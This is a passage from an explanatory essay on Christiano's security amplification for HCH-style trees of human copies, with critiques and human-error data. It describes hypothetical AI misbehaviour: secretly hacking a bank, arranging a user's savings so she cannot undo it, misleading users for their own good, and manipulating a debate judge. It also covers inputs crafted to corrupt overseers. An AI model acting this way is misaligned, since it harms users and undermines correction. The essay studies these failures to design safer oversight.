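The method is extremely slow. Trying every cut of every part of a twenty-word sentence takes 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, separate questions about what a phrase means. If copies could reuse each other's answers, they would need only 210, one for each run of consecutive words. Christiano would also spread the cutting over more than one round. A copy handling a thousand-word message could read whole sentences if an earlier round had produced a model that handles sentences word by word.

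### A magic phrase

Suppose a person turns against the project whenever they see the words "not playing solitaire". Christiano makes the example harder by supposing that just thinking of the phrase is enough. Someone reading one letter at a time might then fail at "not playing so", when they guess the rest. An attacker who knows this weakness puts the phrase in a message to the tree.

With meta-execution, the tree can conclude that someone isn't playing solitaire without any copy having the words "not", "playing" and "solitaire" in mind together. Different copies handle each word. The copy who puts the sentence together sees only that [1] doesn't have the property [2], and another copy knows that [2] is the property of currently performing the action [3].

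The phrase could still turn up in messages that the copies write to each other. They can't deliberately avoid words that they don't know are dangerous, so Christiano would have them vary their wording at random. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which the copies are likely to write one particular odd phrase despite this randomness, which should be much harder than typing the phrase. This defense only works if the phrase is unusual. If the person fails on reading "one more", Christiano thinks they probably can't be protected, because they weren't secure enough to begin with.

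Small questions and random wording are meant to turn a failure that an attacker could cause every time into a rare accident. In a very large computation, somebody may still write the phrase by chance, so the method also needs voting, which can make the failure even rarer.

### Arguments that persuade too well

An argument is harder to break down than a phrase, because someone has to judge whether the argument holds. Christiano worries that arguments from systems more intelligent than people might be convincing whether or not they were true. He would ask a copy more abstract questions, such as whether step [3] follows from steps [1] and [2], instead of asking whether they are convinced. Other copies could then judge from the list of steps whether someone who reasoned that way should have been convinced. This might filter out arguments that rely on an emotional reaction.

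A false argument could conceivably pass every such check. The argument would look sound, and so would the steps people used to judge it, the steps they used to judge those steps, and so on. Christiano finds it hard to think of a plausible example and suspects that an argument this robust might be convincing for good reasons. He thinks it much more likely that people can't judge arguments abstractly at all and will have to read them whole.

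The checks don't help with Udell's torture threat either. The proof in that example is sound, so careful checking would confirm it, and the danger lies in what the reader does next. In a note he later added to his proposal, Christiano wrote that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

### Measuring how simple a question is

To show that small pieces are safe, we need a way to measure how small a piece is. Christiano's measure is based on how likely a question is to come up. Counting words wouldn't work, since the magic phrase has only three.

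He reuses the well-meaning person from his estimate of how common attacks are, who picks questions at random and half the time picks a subquestion of another random question. Let µ(*Q*) be the probability that this process produces the question *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then

*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion draws has about 30. "Simple" here means common, so a short but bizarre phrase can be very complex.

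Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Let *k*⁰ be the complexity of the foundational questions at the bottom of the tree, which are too simple to split any further. Christiano hopes that

*k*ᴬ > *k*⁰.

If so, and if people can always split a question above *k*⁰ into strictly simpler ones, a group can take a question complex enough to contain an attack and split it until every piece is below *k*ᴬ. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and after enough repetitions nobody could find an attack in practice. Christiano guesses that attacks begin to appear somewhere between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ random questions, which would put *k*ᴬ between about 27 and 100 bits.

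It isn't obvious that a subquestion is simpler than the question it came from. Consider "Did the 1930 tariff cause the Great Depression?", which might lead someone to ask when the tariff took effect. Many other questions about the tariff would lead to the same subquestion. Call the subquestion *Q*′ and its possible parents *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, and suppose that each parent has *N* subquestions. The person in Christiano's thought experiment reaches *Q*′ through *Q*₁ with probability ½ × µ(*Q*₁) × 1/*N*. Adding up the routes through all the parents gives

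µ(*Q*′) ≥ [µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …] / 2*N*.

With 16 subquestions per question, 2*N* is 32, or 2⁵. If there are *M* parents and all are equally likely, taking logarithms gives

*k*(*Q*′) ≤ *k*(*Q*₁) + 5 − log₂ *M*.

A subquestion is certain to be simpler than its parent questions if it has more than 32 of them. This means it must leave out at least about 5 bits of information, so that someone who sees only the subquestion can't easily guess which question led to it. If 1,024 equally likely questions lead someone to ask when the tariff took effect, that subquestion leaves out 10 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than any of them. When each question leads to more subquestions, each subquestion must leave out more information, about 11 bits if there are 1,000 per question.

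The result is encouraging for dates, definitions and other facts that come up in many questions. It is less encouraging for a question about the exact wording of clause 41 in one contract, because that question has few possible parents. A subquestion that only rephrases its parent may discard nothing, and then the formula doesn't guarantee any progress. However, the formula is only a lower bound on µ(*Q*′), and a subquestion may also be common for other reasons.

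Christiano extends the measure to all the questions that a tree sends out. If η(*Q*) is the probability of *Q* among those questions, the complexity of η is the largest value of log (η(*Q*)/µ(*Q*)) over all *Q*. If some question appears 1,000 times as often in the tree as in the random process, the complexity is at least about 10 bits. The further η is from µ, the less reliable a safety test based on µ becomes.

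He is sure this isn't the right definition and expects a better one to replace it. He thinks the links between questions and subquestions will need to spread out, so that no small set of questions leads mainly back to itself. The argument also covers only attacks on individuals, but a group can go wrong even though every member behaves well, as in the earlier example about working out what a user wants and then how best to achieve it.

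### How few words a copy may read

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) distinguishes two roles for the person in the tree that people tend to confuse. A "high bandwidth" overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and may read as much as they can in that time. A "low bandwidth" overseer may respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite list and has to pass everything else on unread. This limit also covers the answers to subquestions, because otherwise the overseer could read a hundred six-word messages, which together make a fairly long text.

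Saunders calculates that Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs corresponds to two to seven arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000, 10 to 38 words of typical English, or an image of 6 to 24 pixels in sixteen shades of grey. Udell reports Christiano's estimate of a safe length as about six common English words. This is lower than Saunders's minimum of ten words mainly because it treats English as less predictable. A choice among 10⁸ possibilities carries 27 bits, which is ten words at 2.7 bits each or six words at 4.5. Both limits are far stricter than the 280 characters Udell used to argue that bad inputs exist.

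Udell finds it very hard to see how six common words could turn a thoughtful researcher against a project, and asks readers to recall the shortest argument that ever changed their mind about a question of values. Limiting message length also reduces the damage if a copy comes across something harmful in their own research, because they can't pass it on in full. But the tree has to be larger, because each copy does less of the thinking.

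Because the list of inputs is finite, someone could write down the person's answer to each one and then replace the person with the table. A table of a billion short answers would fit on a laptop. Anyone who doubts that a program could write a good economic policy by consulting such a table, however many times, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could. The tree's intelligence would have to come almost entirely from how the answers are combined.

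Saunders points out that this makes it easy to become overconfident about amplification. People picture competent humans with fifteen minutes each, find the scheme plausible, and then count Christiano's optimism as further evidence. But Christiano is most optimistic about the low-bandwidth version. The high-bandwidth version keeps human common sense, but one corrupted copy can easily corrupt others, and the risk grows with the size of the tree. After separating the two versions, Saunders thought the plan was less likely to work.

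A reader of Saunders's post suggested using a high-bandwidth tree only to design the low-bandwidth one. A tree of 10¹⁵ consultations might be large enough for this and still avoid an attack that a tree of 10²⁰ would encounter. But the people checking the design would be relying on luck, because if the smaller tree did encounter an attack, it could hide the harmful message in its design and corrupt them too.

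### Rules, refusals and checkers

Udell would combine short messages with several other safeguards. One is a rulebook that the person agrees to follow before training begins. It forbids open-ended searches. It might also tell the person to reply that they can't safely answer questions about politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice), where threats like the one Udell describes arise. A model trained on this person's behaviour should learn to refuse such questions too. The rules can exclude whole subjects, so nobody has to identify every bad input in advance.

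That leaves the tree unable to help with those subjects. Wei Dai pointed out that rivals and potential partners may pose decision-theoretic problems whether or not the tree is willing to think about them, and that a tree which avoids politics can't contribute much to moral and social progress. Udell accepts this limit on politics, because people reason so badly about it that it is best left to a later, safer system. Udell worries more about decision theory, since designing that later system may require some of it.

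Rules may also fail when they matter most. Another reader noted that the model might encounter a stronger reason to break a rule than any in its training. The training examples wouldn't determine its response, so some models would follow the rule and others wouldn't.

Udell's remaining safeguard is to have other copies check each copy's work and remove anyone who seems to have turned against the project. This roughly doubles the work the tree requires. But a checker who reads everything the first copy read will also read the bad input, so checkers would need to see the record in small pieces or judge only the copy's answers. Saunders suggested to Udell that AI systems could instead debate in front of a human judge whether a question is too manipulative for people to read. But a debater could win by manipulating the judge.

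Udell concludes that some combination of these measures should work, though the resulting system would be slower and less capable than its competitors. That may be right, but Udell is relying on judgement and doesn't estimate what share of bad inputs each safeguard would stop, or how often an input that gets past one would get past the others.

### Skills that don't survive being cut up

People can do many things they can't explain. A bilingual person can read a sentence and translate it, but couldn't write down most of what they know about the two languages. If they see only fragments, much of that knowledge goes unused. Wei Dai proposed this example, and Christiano agrees that translation quality will fall.

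In 2018 Wei Dai argued that the same problem affects the qualities that are supposed to make the tree safe. People understand requests by drawing on context they can't spell out, often without noticing that a sentence was ambiguous. To be helpful, they form a picture of the user, guess what the user would mind, and weigh the request against keeping the user in control. A tree that does all this in fragments may take requests too literally without anyone in it noticing. This is a serious objection because security amplification could protect people's good faith in a way that leaves them little chance to exercise it.

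Wei Dai gives the example of an AI system that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know its user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence. It would be bad faith if the system hid the theft because it expected the user to stop it. Christiano thinks a system can reliably avoid such deliberate evasion without understanding people as well as a person does, and that the knowledge not to rob banks is easy enough to add. This distinction reduces what has to be preserved when questions are split into smaller ones, but it doesn't show that the rest will be preserved.

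Christiano accepts the loss of skills and keeps cutting the questions down. After enough rounds, the copies may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond to only about the billion most common questions. This overseer only needs to be universal, meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily intelligent. A tree that had lost its French could then relearn it from dictionaries, translated books and human translators.

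A game about images, which Saunders describes in Christiano's words, gives some evidence that small pieces can add up. Two debaters argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who can look at only one pixel. One debater says it is a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first might say that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on until they are arguing about one pixel. Christiano played three rounds and thought that an honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that a tree could recognise a cat even though nobody in it sees one. A reader replied that this works only for differences people can describe. Most people can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

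Relearning also has problems. If the copies contribute little except literal-minded steps, Wei Dai sees no clear advantage in using the tree over training a model directly on French texts. Before it can translate, the tree may have to learn something harder than the skill it lost, such as a full explicit theory of grammar and idiom. Learning about helpfulness from people outside the tree raises the original difficulty again, because long exchanges might expose those people to an attack and teach the tree their corrupted views, while short ones might miss what it needs to know.

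Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the whole plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He writes that Christiano's replies seem to settle one difficulty while making others worse, and that no single consistent set-up seems to solve them all. The size of the questions is an example. Smaller questions are safer but lose more of what people know, and nobody has shown that any size is both small enough to be safe and large enough to be universal. Christiano doesn't claim to have found one. He thinks that if amplification works well, it is about equally likely to rest on a small set of basic questions that researchers understand or on a messier set learned from people.

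People could test some of this without any advanced AI, by playing the copies themselves. Christiano tried meta-execution as part of a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to write software. Few others pursued it. Someone who later searched the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

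## The view that rare inputs are not the main danger

Voting and small questions both guard against rare events, such as a lapse that happens once in a million days or a phrase that turns a person against the project. Some critics expect these trees to fail for much more ordinary reasons. They think habits that most people share could corrupt the answer long before anyone reads such a phrase.

### Patterns that repair themselves

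Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, considered an idealised tree in which each copy of the person has two weeks to work. Steiner accepts that it is almost impossible to make a mind that no exotic input could break, but thinks such inputs probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary searches for them. Steiner worries more about attractors, which are patterns that messages drift into simply because of how people read and write.

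An attractor is a small subset of all possible messages that keeps a conversation inside it. If *f*(*m*) is what the person writes after reading message *m*, a set *A* is an attractor when *f*(*m*) is in *A* for every *m* in *A*. Very sad text would be an attractor if people who read it always wrote more of it. Careful reasoning might be one too, which would be good.

Steiner illustrates the danger with a scene from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Harry can send notes back in time and wants the prime factors of 181,429. He plans to read a note from his future self, multiply the two numbers on it and, if the product is wrong, send back a different pair. Only the correct pair, 397 and 457, would come back unchanged, so he expects to find it on the note. Instead the note tells him not to mess with time, and Harry is so shaken that he copies out the warning and sends that back. His fear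 makes the loop stable, but the note doesn't contain the factors.

In a tree, questions travel down and answers travel up, and the definition fits neatly only for the questions. The first subquestion a copy sends depends only on the question it received, because no answers have come back yet. Following the first subquestions down the tree therefore gives *x*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*f*(*x*)) and so on. In a finite tree, every such chain must end with a copy who asks nothing. If a question about malaria vaccines always led to one about anti-malarial drugs, and vice versa, the chain would never end. But a chain can repeat a pattern before it ends, as when each question is as gloomy as the one before until a copy answers without asking anything.

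The answers matter more, since the last of them is the output. A copy's answer depends on its own question and on every reply it receives, so a small set of replies would almost never determine that answer regardless of the question. Steiner therefore defines a *probable attractor* as a set that messages stay in with high probability, given everything else that might influence the writer. If that probability is 90% at each level, messages stay in the set for nine levels about 39% of the time. At 99%, they do so about 91% of the time. Messages can even stay in the set forever if the chance of leaving falls quickly enough from level to level. If that chance is 10% at the first level and halves at each later level, there is an 81% chance that they never leave.

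Steiner thinks a message that brainwashes its readers into passing it on would make a terrible attractor. If a precise pattern of flashing lights had this effect, one reader's small mistake in reproducing it would leave the next with a harmless flicker, and the pattern would be lost. A lasting attractor has to correct itself, so that when a message strays a little, people's normal reactions bring the next one closer again. A sad story, for example, is still sad when someone retells it in their own words. Steiner expects the biggest attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11". Christiano's defence, varying the wording at random, would disrupt an attractor that depends on an exact phrase but would do little against one that depends on a mood.

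Steiner guesses that real attractors include emotional styles and ways of framing a problem, which people tend to adopt once someone has suggested them. Another possible attractor is an apparent solution to the whole problem, which seems too important not to pass on. Jokes and seductive conspiracy theories might spread even among people who had resolved to stick to their task. Few of these are bad in themselves, but they last because of quirks of human psychology, and Steiner expects the answers to get worse as more of the tree falls into them.

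Udell had based his case for dangerous inputs partly on the idea of a text that works like flashing lights. But he agreed that such inputs are less of a problem as long as the tree doesn't create any adversaries of its own.

That condition matters because a person who has turned against the project doesn't have to pass on the message that converted them. They can write a new argument for each reader and revise it whenever it stops working. Steiner's point is therefore much stronger against messages that merely copy themselves than against people who have changed sides. Steiner describes the list of attractors as speculation, but it identifies a different possible source of trouble, the effect of many hand-offs on ordinary messages, which researchers can study with volunteers. Attractors may also be easier to remove than exotic inputs, since changing how the tree works can eliminate them.

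Some errors may be harder to remove because the person brings them to every consultation. Suppose a question requires progress in philosophy and the person is stuck in an unproductive frame of mind. Every new copy starts out stuck in the same way, and the person at the root interprets the replies with the same outlook. They could ask the copies for arguments that might change their mind, but Steiner expects the tree to return the arguments that spread best, which may not be the true ones. The outcome would then depend heavily on "philosophical luck", meaning whether the person happened to start with a good outlook.

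### A very large bureaucracy

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the tree would fail at the more basic task of dividing up problems and handing the pieces to others. In what he called an uncharitable rant, published in 2022, he renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", though he warned that his considered views were usually kinder. In both a tree and a bureaucracy, people with little time have to do this task, and real organisations are notoriously bad at it.

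Wentworth argues that a tree could suffer the dysfunction of a bureaucracy even though copies of one person want the same things and so have no office politics. He says most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help. Government intelligence services exist to inform the person at the top, much as a tree does, and he finds them just as dysfunctional as other bureaucracies. He attributes this to a shortage of clean ways to divide problems. A production line works because somebody has already found a good way to divide the work. People rarely find new ones, and a tree would need them for every part of a hard problem. A single part that nobody can divide might be enough to ruin the result.

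A commenter who had worked on engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to one another, because the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. The commenter expected the project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

More copies don't help with some of these problems. Someone who knows too little about a field to tell an expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either. The person at the root may also fail to convey what they want. Software developers often build the wrong thing even after a full and honest explanation from their boss. If the root's instructions are misleading one time in ten and nobody notices, about a tenth of the final answers will be wrong even if the other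 billion consultations go perfectly. Cutting ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would not reduce that error rate.

Wei Dai thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists mostly blame waste in organisations on their members' conflicting interests, and it isn't clear why the waste would remain if everyone had the same interests and labour was free. Wentworth replied that people who agree on their goals still lack information about one another's work. People can learn from prices, for example, what a choice costs someone else. Another commenter had lived in a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed to pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. That ended most of the negotiation. They had always trusted one another, but hadn't known what each activity was worth to the others. Wei Dai accepted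 that finding out such things takes work, but pointed out that a tree has plenty of free labour to do it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected copies to organise themselves better than people do, because developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, while an organisation has to teach its procedures to every employee. He added that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model stands in for about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) agents, and that this scale might allow entirely new ways of working. Wentworth accepted the first point, but said that anyone who relies on it should be testing such procedures on people now. He rejected the second because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

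Another defender suggested that the person at the root could pass the question, undivided, to a community of copies, where many teams would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. The tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Wentworth objected that this only works if the person knows how to run such a community and make the checking useful. If the answer to every problem is that the people inside can deal with it, the plan depends on a long list of unstated requirements, and nobody has checked whether real people meet them. Asking the copies what should be on the list doesn't help much, because they would have to ask further copies what to ask, and it is unclear why the copies at the end of the chain would know.

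The defender replied that the list is the reason for having a human in the tree, since anyone who could write it out in full would hardly need the human. A well-chosen team with a few weeks and its own tree, the defender argued, would probably find most of what was missing. Wentworth answered that nobody could tell if the team had failed to do so. If the tree overlooks an important question that its users don't know about either, the output will look complete to them.

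The remaining dispute is whether a badly organised tree would give wrong answers or merely disappointing ones. The defender saw no strong reason to expect a wrong answer rather than an honest report that the copies had got stuck. That reply is fair when the copies know they are stuck, but it is weaker for the failures Wentworth emphasises, in which everyone solves the wrong problem without noticing. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about questions about the real world.

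### Bad groups of good members

Even a well-organised tree can behave badly when no individual in it does. In Christiano's example, one copy works out what the user wants and another works out how best to achieve it. Suppose the user has asked for help with her savings. The first copy reports, accurately, that she wants a secure retirement. The second sees only that report and looks for the best way to achieve that goal. It notices that people often sell their investments in a panic, and recommends putting the money where she can't withdraw it.

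Both answers are honest and sensible, but together they treat her changes of mind as a risk to manage. One person who did both jobs might have thought to ask her first. Voting won't catch this problem, because every copy would approve of both answers. Smaller questions may make the problem more likely, since fewer copies can see that the advice takes control away from her.

Christiano concludes that the people in the tree need to be sensible and also to know which kinds of optimisation make a system resist correction, so that they can avoid setting them up. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably do this today, but his optimism depends mainly on researchers coming to understand the problem better. He is more confident that harmful patterns that spread from copy to copy can be handled, because voting and splitting can be applied to groups as well as individuals.

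One of Udell's readers raised the related difficulty that a perfect imitation of a person does what the person would do, which may not be to answer the question. If everyone in the tree knew that only the output "42" would save the world, they would give that output even when asked for the capital of France. More realistically, the tree might be able to output something far more valuable than an answer to the user's question. A thoughtful person with the tree's resources might decide to say that instead, or even to mislead the user for the user's own good.

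Udell wanted a meek assistant that works on whatever people ask. The reader pointed out that the reason to trust the tree is that it imitates a trustworthy person, and a meek assistant would sometimes have to do things that person wouldn't. In Christiano's terms, a copy who misleads the user is no longer corrigible. But nothing has corrupted this copy, and every other copy would agree with its decision, so the failure may not be rare.

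### Whether unaided research would do better

A reader of Steiner's post thought that arguments of this kind prove too much. If people can find a way to make advanced AI safe, a reliable imitation of them with far more time should find it too. If the imitation would drift into strange patterns or botch the work, human researchers presumably would as well. The comparison fails only if the imitation differs from ordinary research in some important way, is harder to build than another solution, or arrives too late to be useful.

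Steiner agreed that a person's ordinary life can also be seen as a process with probable attractors, but thought a tree would be worse for two main reasons. A research community contains many kinds of people, while a tree is a "monoculture" of one mind, with no one of a different temperament to break the pattern. Steiner expected this to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and weirder. People also carry over vastly more from one day to the next than a copy can fit into a message, and Steiner expected this limit to push the copies further from their normal behaviour.

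The reader suggested remedies for both. The tree could imitate a whole group of researchers instead of one person. It could also work as a chain, in which each copy studies the previous copy's best ideas and spends the remaining time improving them. A million two-week turns would be about 38,000 years of research. Each copy would have to relearn the earlier work from notes, and some intuitions would be lost, but longer turns would reduce both the relearning and the loss. Steiner thought such problems had fairly obvious solutions for exact imitations of people but were harder to solve for a model trained to approximate a tree.

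The comparison is a good answer to anyone who argues only that people make mistakes. It is a weaker defence of the trees in Christiano's security plan, because the copies in them read a few words at a time and have no experience of the wider problem. Ordinary researchers can also run experiments, which sometimes refute even ideas that spread well. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a society of copies that could also run experiments.

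None of these critics denies outright that rare failures matter. Steiner comes closest, but only for exotic inputs that people might meet by accident, and the danger would return if an adversary searched for such inputs. Wentworth ranks rare failures below everyday incompetence, but warns that in a huge tree even an occasional copy who abandons its task to send an "urgent" message to the root could start something that spreads. Christiano thinks the problem of a group that behaves badly although its members are good must be solved as well as rare failures, not instead of them. The comparison with ordinary research is only about whether a tree would suffer from rare failures more than its makers already do, and leaves open how much those failures matter.

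## How often does a single consultation fail?

Nobody has counted how often a careful person fails in a fifteen-minute consultation inside a tree. Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on a related problem, estimating how likely an operator is to make a mistake such as misreading a gauge. Safety assessments need these estimates because such a mistake can cause an accident even in a plant with excellent pumps and valves. This practice, called human reliability analysis, is the best available guide to how often people make honest mistakes, but it has almost nothing on how often they stop cooperating.

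### How engineers put a number on human error

Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out one of the earliest methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst splits a task into small acts, such as reading a gauge or turning a dial, and looks up a base error rate for each. The analyst then adjusts the rates for conditions such as stress, accounts for the chance that one error makes the next more likely, and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure.

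Suppose an operator misreads a gauge three times in a thousand and turns the wrong dial once in a thousand. The task fails with probability 1 − 0.997 × 0.999 = 0.003997. Adding the two rates gives 0.004, which is close enough. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a survey for Britain's safety regulator, reports that the handbook allows this shortcut when every rate is 0.01 or less.

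The same calculation applies to a consultation. If a fifteen-minute consultation contains thirty small acts, and each goes wrong once in a thousand times, about 3% of consultations contain a slip. Giving each act its own consultation cuts ε to 0.1%, but the tree then has thirty times as many consultations, so the total number of slips stays about the same.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, is quicker because it treats the task as a whole. The analyst picks one of nine types of task, each with its own base rate. A totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, has a rate of 0.55. The rate is 0.16 for a complex task that takes a lot of understanding and skill, 0.0004 for a familiar and highly practised routine, and 0.00002 for responding to a system that has automated supervision. The analyst then looks through a list of 38 conditions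 that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies:

effect = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1.

In an example that Bell and Holroyd give, a worker follows a procedure to return a system to its original state. The base rate is 0.003, and three conditions apply:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Effect |
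|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 |
| The job goes against a technique the worker has learned | 6 | 1.0 | 5 × 1.0 + 1 = 6.0 |
| The worker misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3 × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 = 0.11, or about one in nine, compared with three in a thousand under good conditions.

SPAR-H, another method developed for the NRC, has only two base rates. One is 0.001, for carrying out an action such as starting a pump. The other is 0.01, for a diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it. Most consultations would count as diagnosis. The analyst multiplies the base rate by up to eight factors, including stress, complexity, training and the time available. In bad conditions this can produce an impossible probability above 1, so SPAR-H has a correction. If *b* is the base rate and *M*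 is the product of the multipliers, the failure probability is

*bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1).

With *b* = 0.01 and *M* = 500, plain multiplication gives 5, and the correction brings this down to 0.83.

All these methods leave a lot to judgement. Bell and Holroyd warn that two people using HEART on the same task can arrive at very different figures, and that it is easy to count a condition twice if the task type already implies it. The result also depends on the rule for combining conditions. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the NRC, covers five activities (detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams) and adds the effects of some conditions where HEART would multiply them. In the example above, adding would give a multiplier of 1 + 0.8 + 5.0 + 2.4 = 9.2 instead of 36.7, and a failure rate of 0.028 instead of 0.11. A later NRC project reviewed the technical basis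 for adding, partly by interviewing the developers of other methods.

There is some evidence that the estimates are roughly right. In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked thirty practitioners to estimate the error rates for thirty tasks, when only the organisers knew the true rates. Ten people used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a faster method from the nuclear industry. With all three methods the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, and no method did clearly better than the others. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate.

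That is respectable for a safety assessment, but it means that if we estimate a thousand failures in a tree, the true number could be a hundred or ten thousand. The study also had to use tasks that people had failed often enough for the failure rate to be known, so its results don't show how well the methods would work for a rate of one in a billion.

### The lowest figures analysts will accept

Some methods give failure probabilities so low that their own users find them hard to believe. If an operator has ten hours for a ten-minute job, a formula based mainly on time can give a probability very close to zero. Many analysts therefore set a lower limit on the probability. NARA, a version of HEART for the nuclear industry, uses limits called "human performance limiting values" to account for causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

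EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), from the Electric Power Research Institute, compares several floors. NRC guidance suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence shouldn't go below about 10⁻⁵, because it is hard to rule out random events such as a heart attack. The French method MERMOS adds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ for failures its users can't foresee. EPRI's own proposal for simple tasks depends on the conditions:

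| Conditions | Proposed floor | Failures in a billion consultations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time is limited or distractions are likely | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| Practised task, plenty of time, few distractions, chances to correct errors | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| The same, with even more time and many signs that action is needed | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |

A tree of a billion consultations would contain about a thousand failures of the kind in the bottom row, which EPRI describes as "almost inconceivable".

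EPRI says that none of the existing floors rests on objective evidence, and thinks some may be too high. For example, analysts typically calculate a 10⁻⁵ chance that a crew will fail to start cooling a certain pool of water in a reactor, although the crew has trained for the task and often has tens of hours to do it. The real failure rates may well be below the floors, but nobody has a way to demonstrate it. The floors are seldom needed, because the usual methods rarely give such low figures. One company in EPRI's survey of US utilities had needed its floor of 10⁻⁵ for only three of 253 human failures.

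### From the control room to a desk

The effects of working conditions probably carry over best. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through some 25,000 papers and other sources from the previous thirty years and found 180 papers with usable data on errors. They kept 32 of HEART's 38 multipliers. Many of the conditions could affect anyone who reads and writes for a living:

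| Condition | Errors become more frequent by up to |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 17 times |
| Time pressure | 11 times |
| Distraction or interruption | 4 times |
| Working at about 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. | 2.4 times |
| Boredom | 1.4 times |
| Each 24 hours without sleep | 1.2 times |

A tree can avoid some of these. Engineers could train the model on a person who is well rested, undisturbed and working in the afternoon, and every copy would start in that state, however long the tree ran. But HEART's base rates already assume good conditions, so these precautions only keep the rate from rising. A fifteen-minute limit may still create time pressure, and the tree's questions may still be unfamiliar.

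Other parts of the method apply less well to desk work. An operator usually has a written procedure and a plant that reacts to mistakes, often with an alarm. Someone who gives a bad answer about economic policy may never learn that it was bad, and an assessor may not be able to tell either. The multipliers are also uncertain at very low error rates, because they come largely from experiments in which errors were common enough to count. A condition that doubles an error rate of 5% might have a quite different effect on a rate of one in a million.

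More simulator data would help with the common errors. At the Halden reactor project in Norway, fourteen crews from a working nuclear plant went through simulated accidents, while teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. Fourteen crews can show which situations are hard, but they can't establish that a failure is rare, because even if all of them succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%. Larger databases of crews' simulator results now exist, including the NRC's SACADA and South Korea's HuREX, but confirming a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would still take about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

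The biggest gap in human reliability analysis is that it assumes the operator wants to keep the plant safe. THERP has no table for how often a clever argument persuades an operator to cause a meltdown. The methods can therefore give a rough ε only for honest mistakes. For work that takes real thought, that ε is probably between one in a thousand and one in ten. At those rates, a tree of a billion consultations would contain between a million and a hundred million honest mistakes.

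### Messages that mislead people

Loss of good faith is harder to measure, but researchers have measured how often messages deceive people. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Phishing emails try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. About 10% of the employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had clicked at least once.

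The total would have stayed at 10% if the same gullible tenth of the workforce had clicked every month, and would have reached 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, if a random tenth had clicked each month. This model is inexact because the emails varied in difficulty, but most of the people who eventually clicked had resisted earlier emails. Resisting a few emails is therefore weak evidence that a person will resist the next one.

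Click rates depended heavily on the wording. Only 1.8% of employees clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. In the notation used earlier, θ(x) was about seventeen times as high for the second message as for the first. An average over all ten campaigns would be a poor guide to the click rate when an attacker sends only the most effective message.

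*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 Anthropic study, looked at longer exchanges. The researchers used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might leave users less able to think or act for themselves. The model flagged severe potential to distort users' beliefs about reality in about one conversation in 1,300, their value judgements in about one in 2,100, and their actions in about one in 6,000. These are rates of potential harm, and the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

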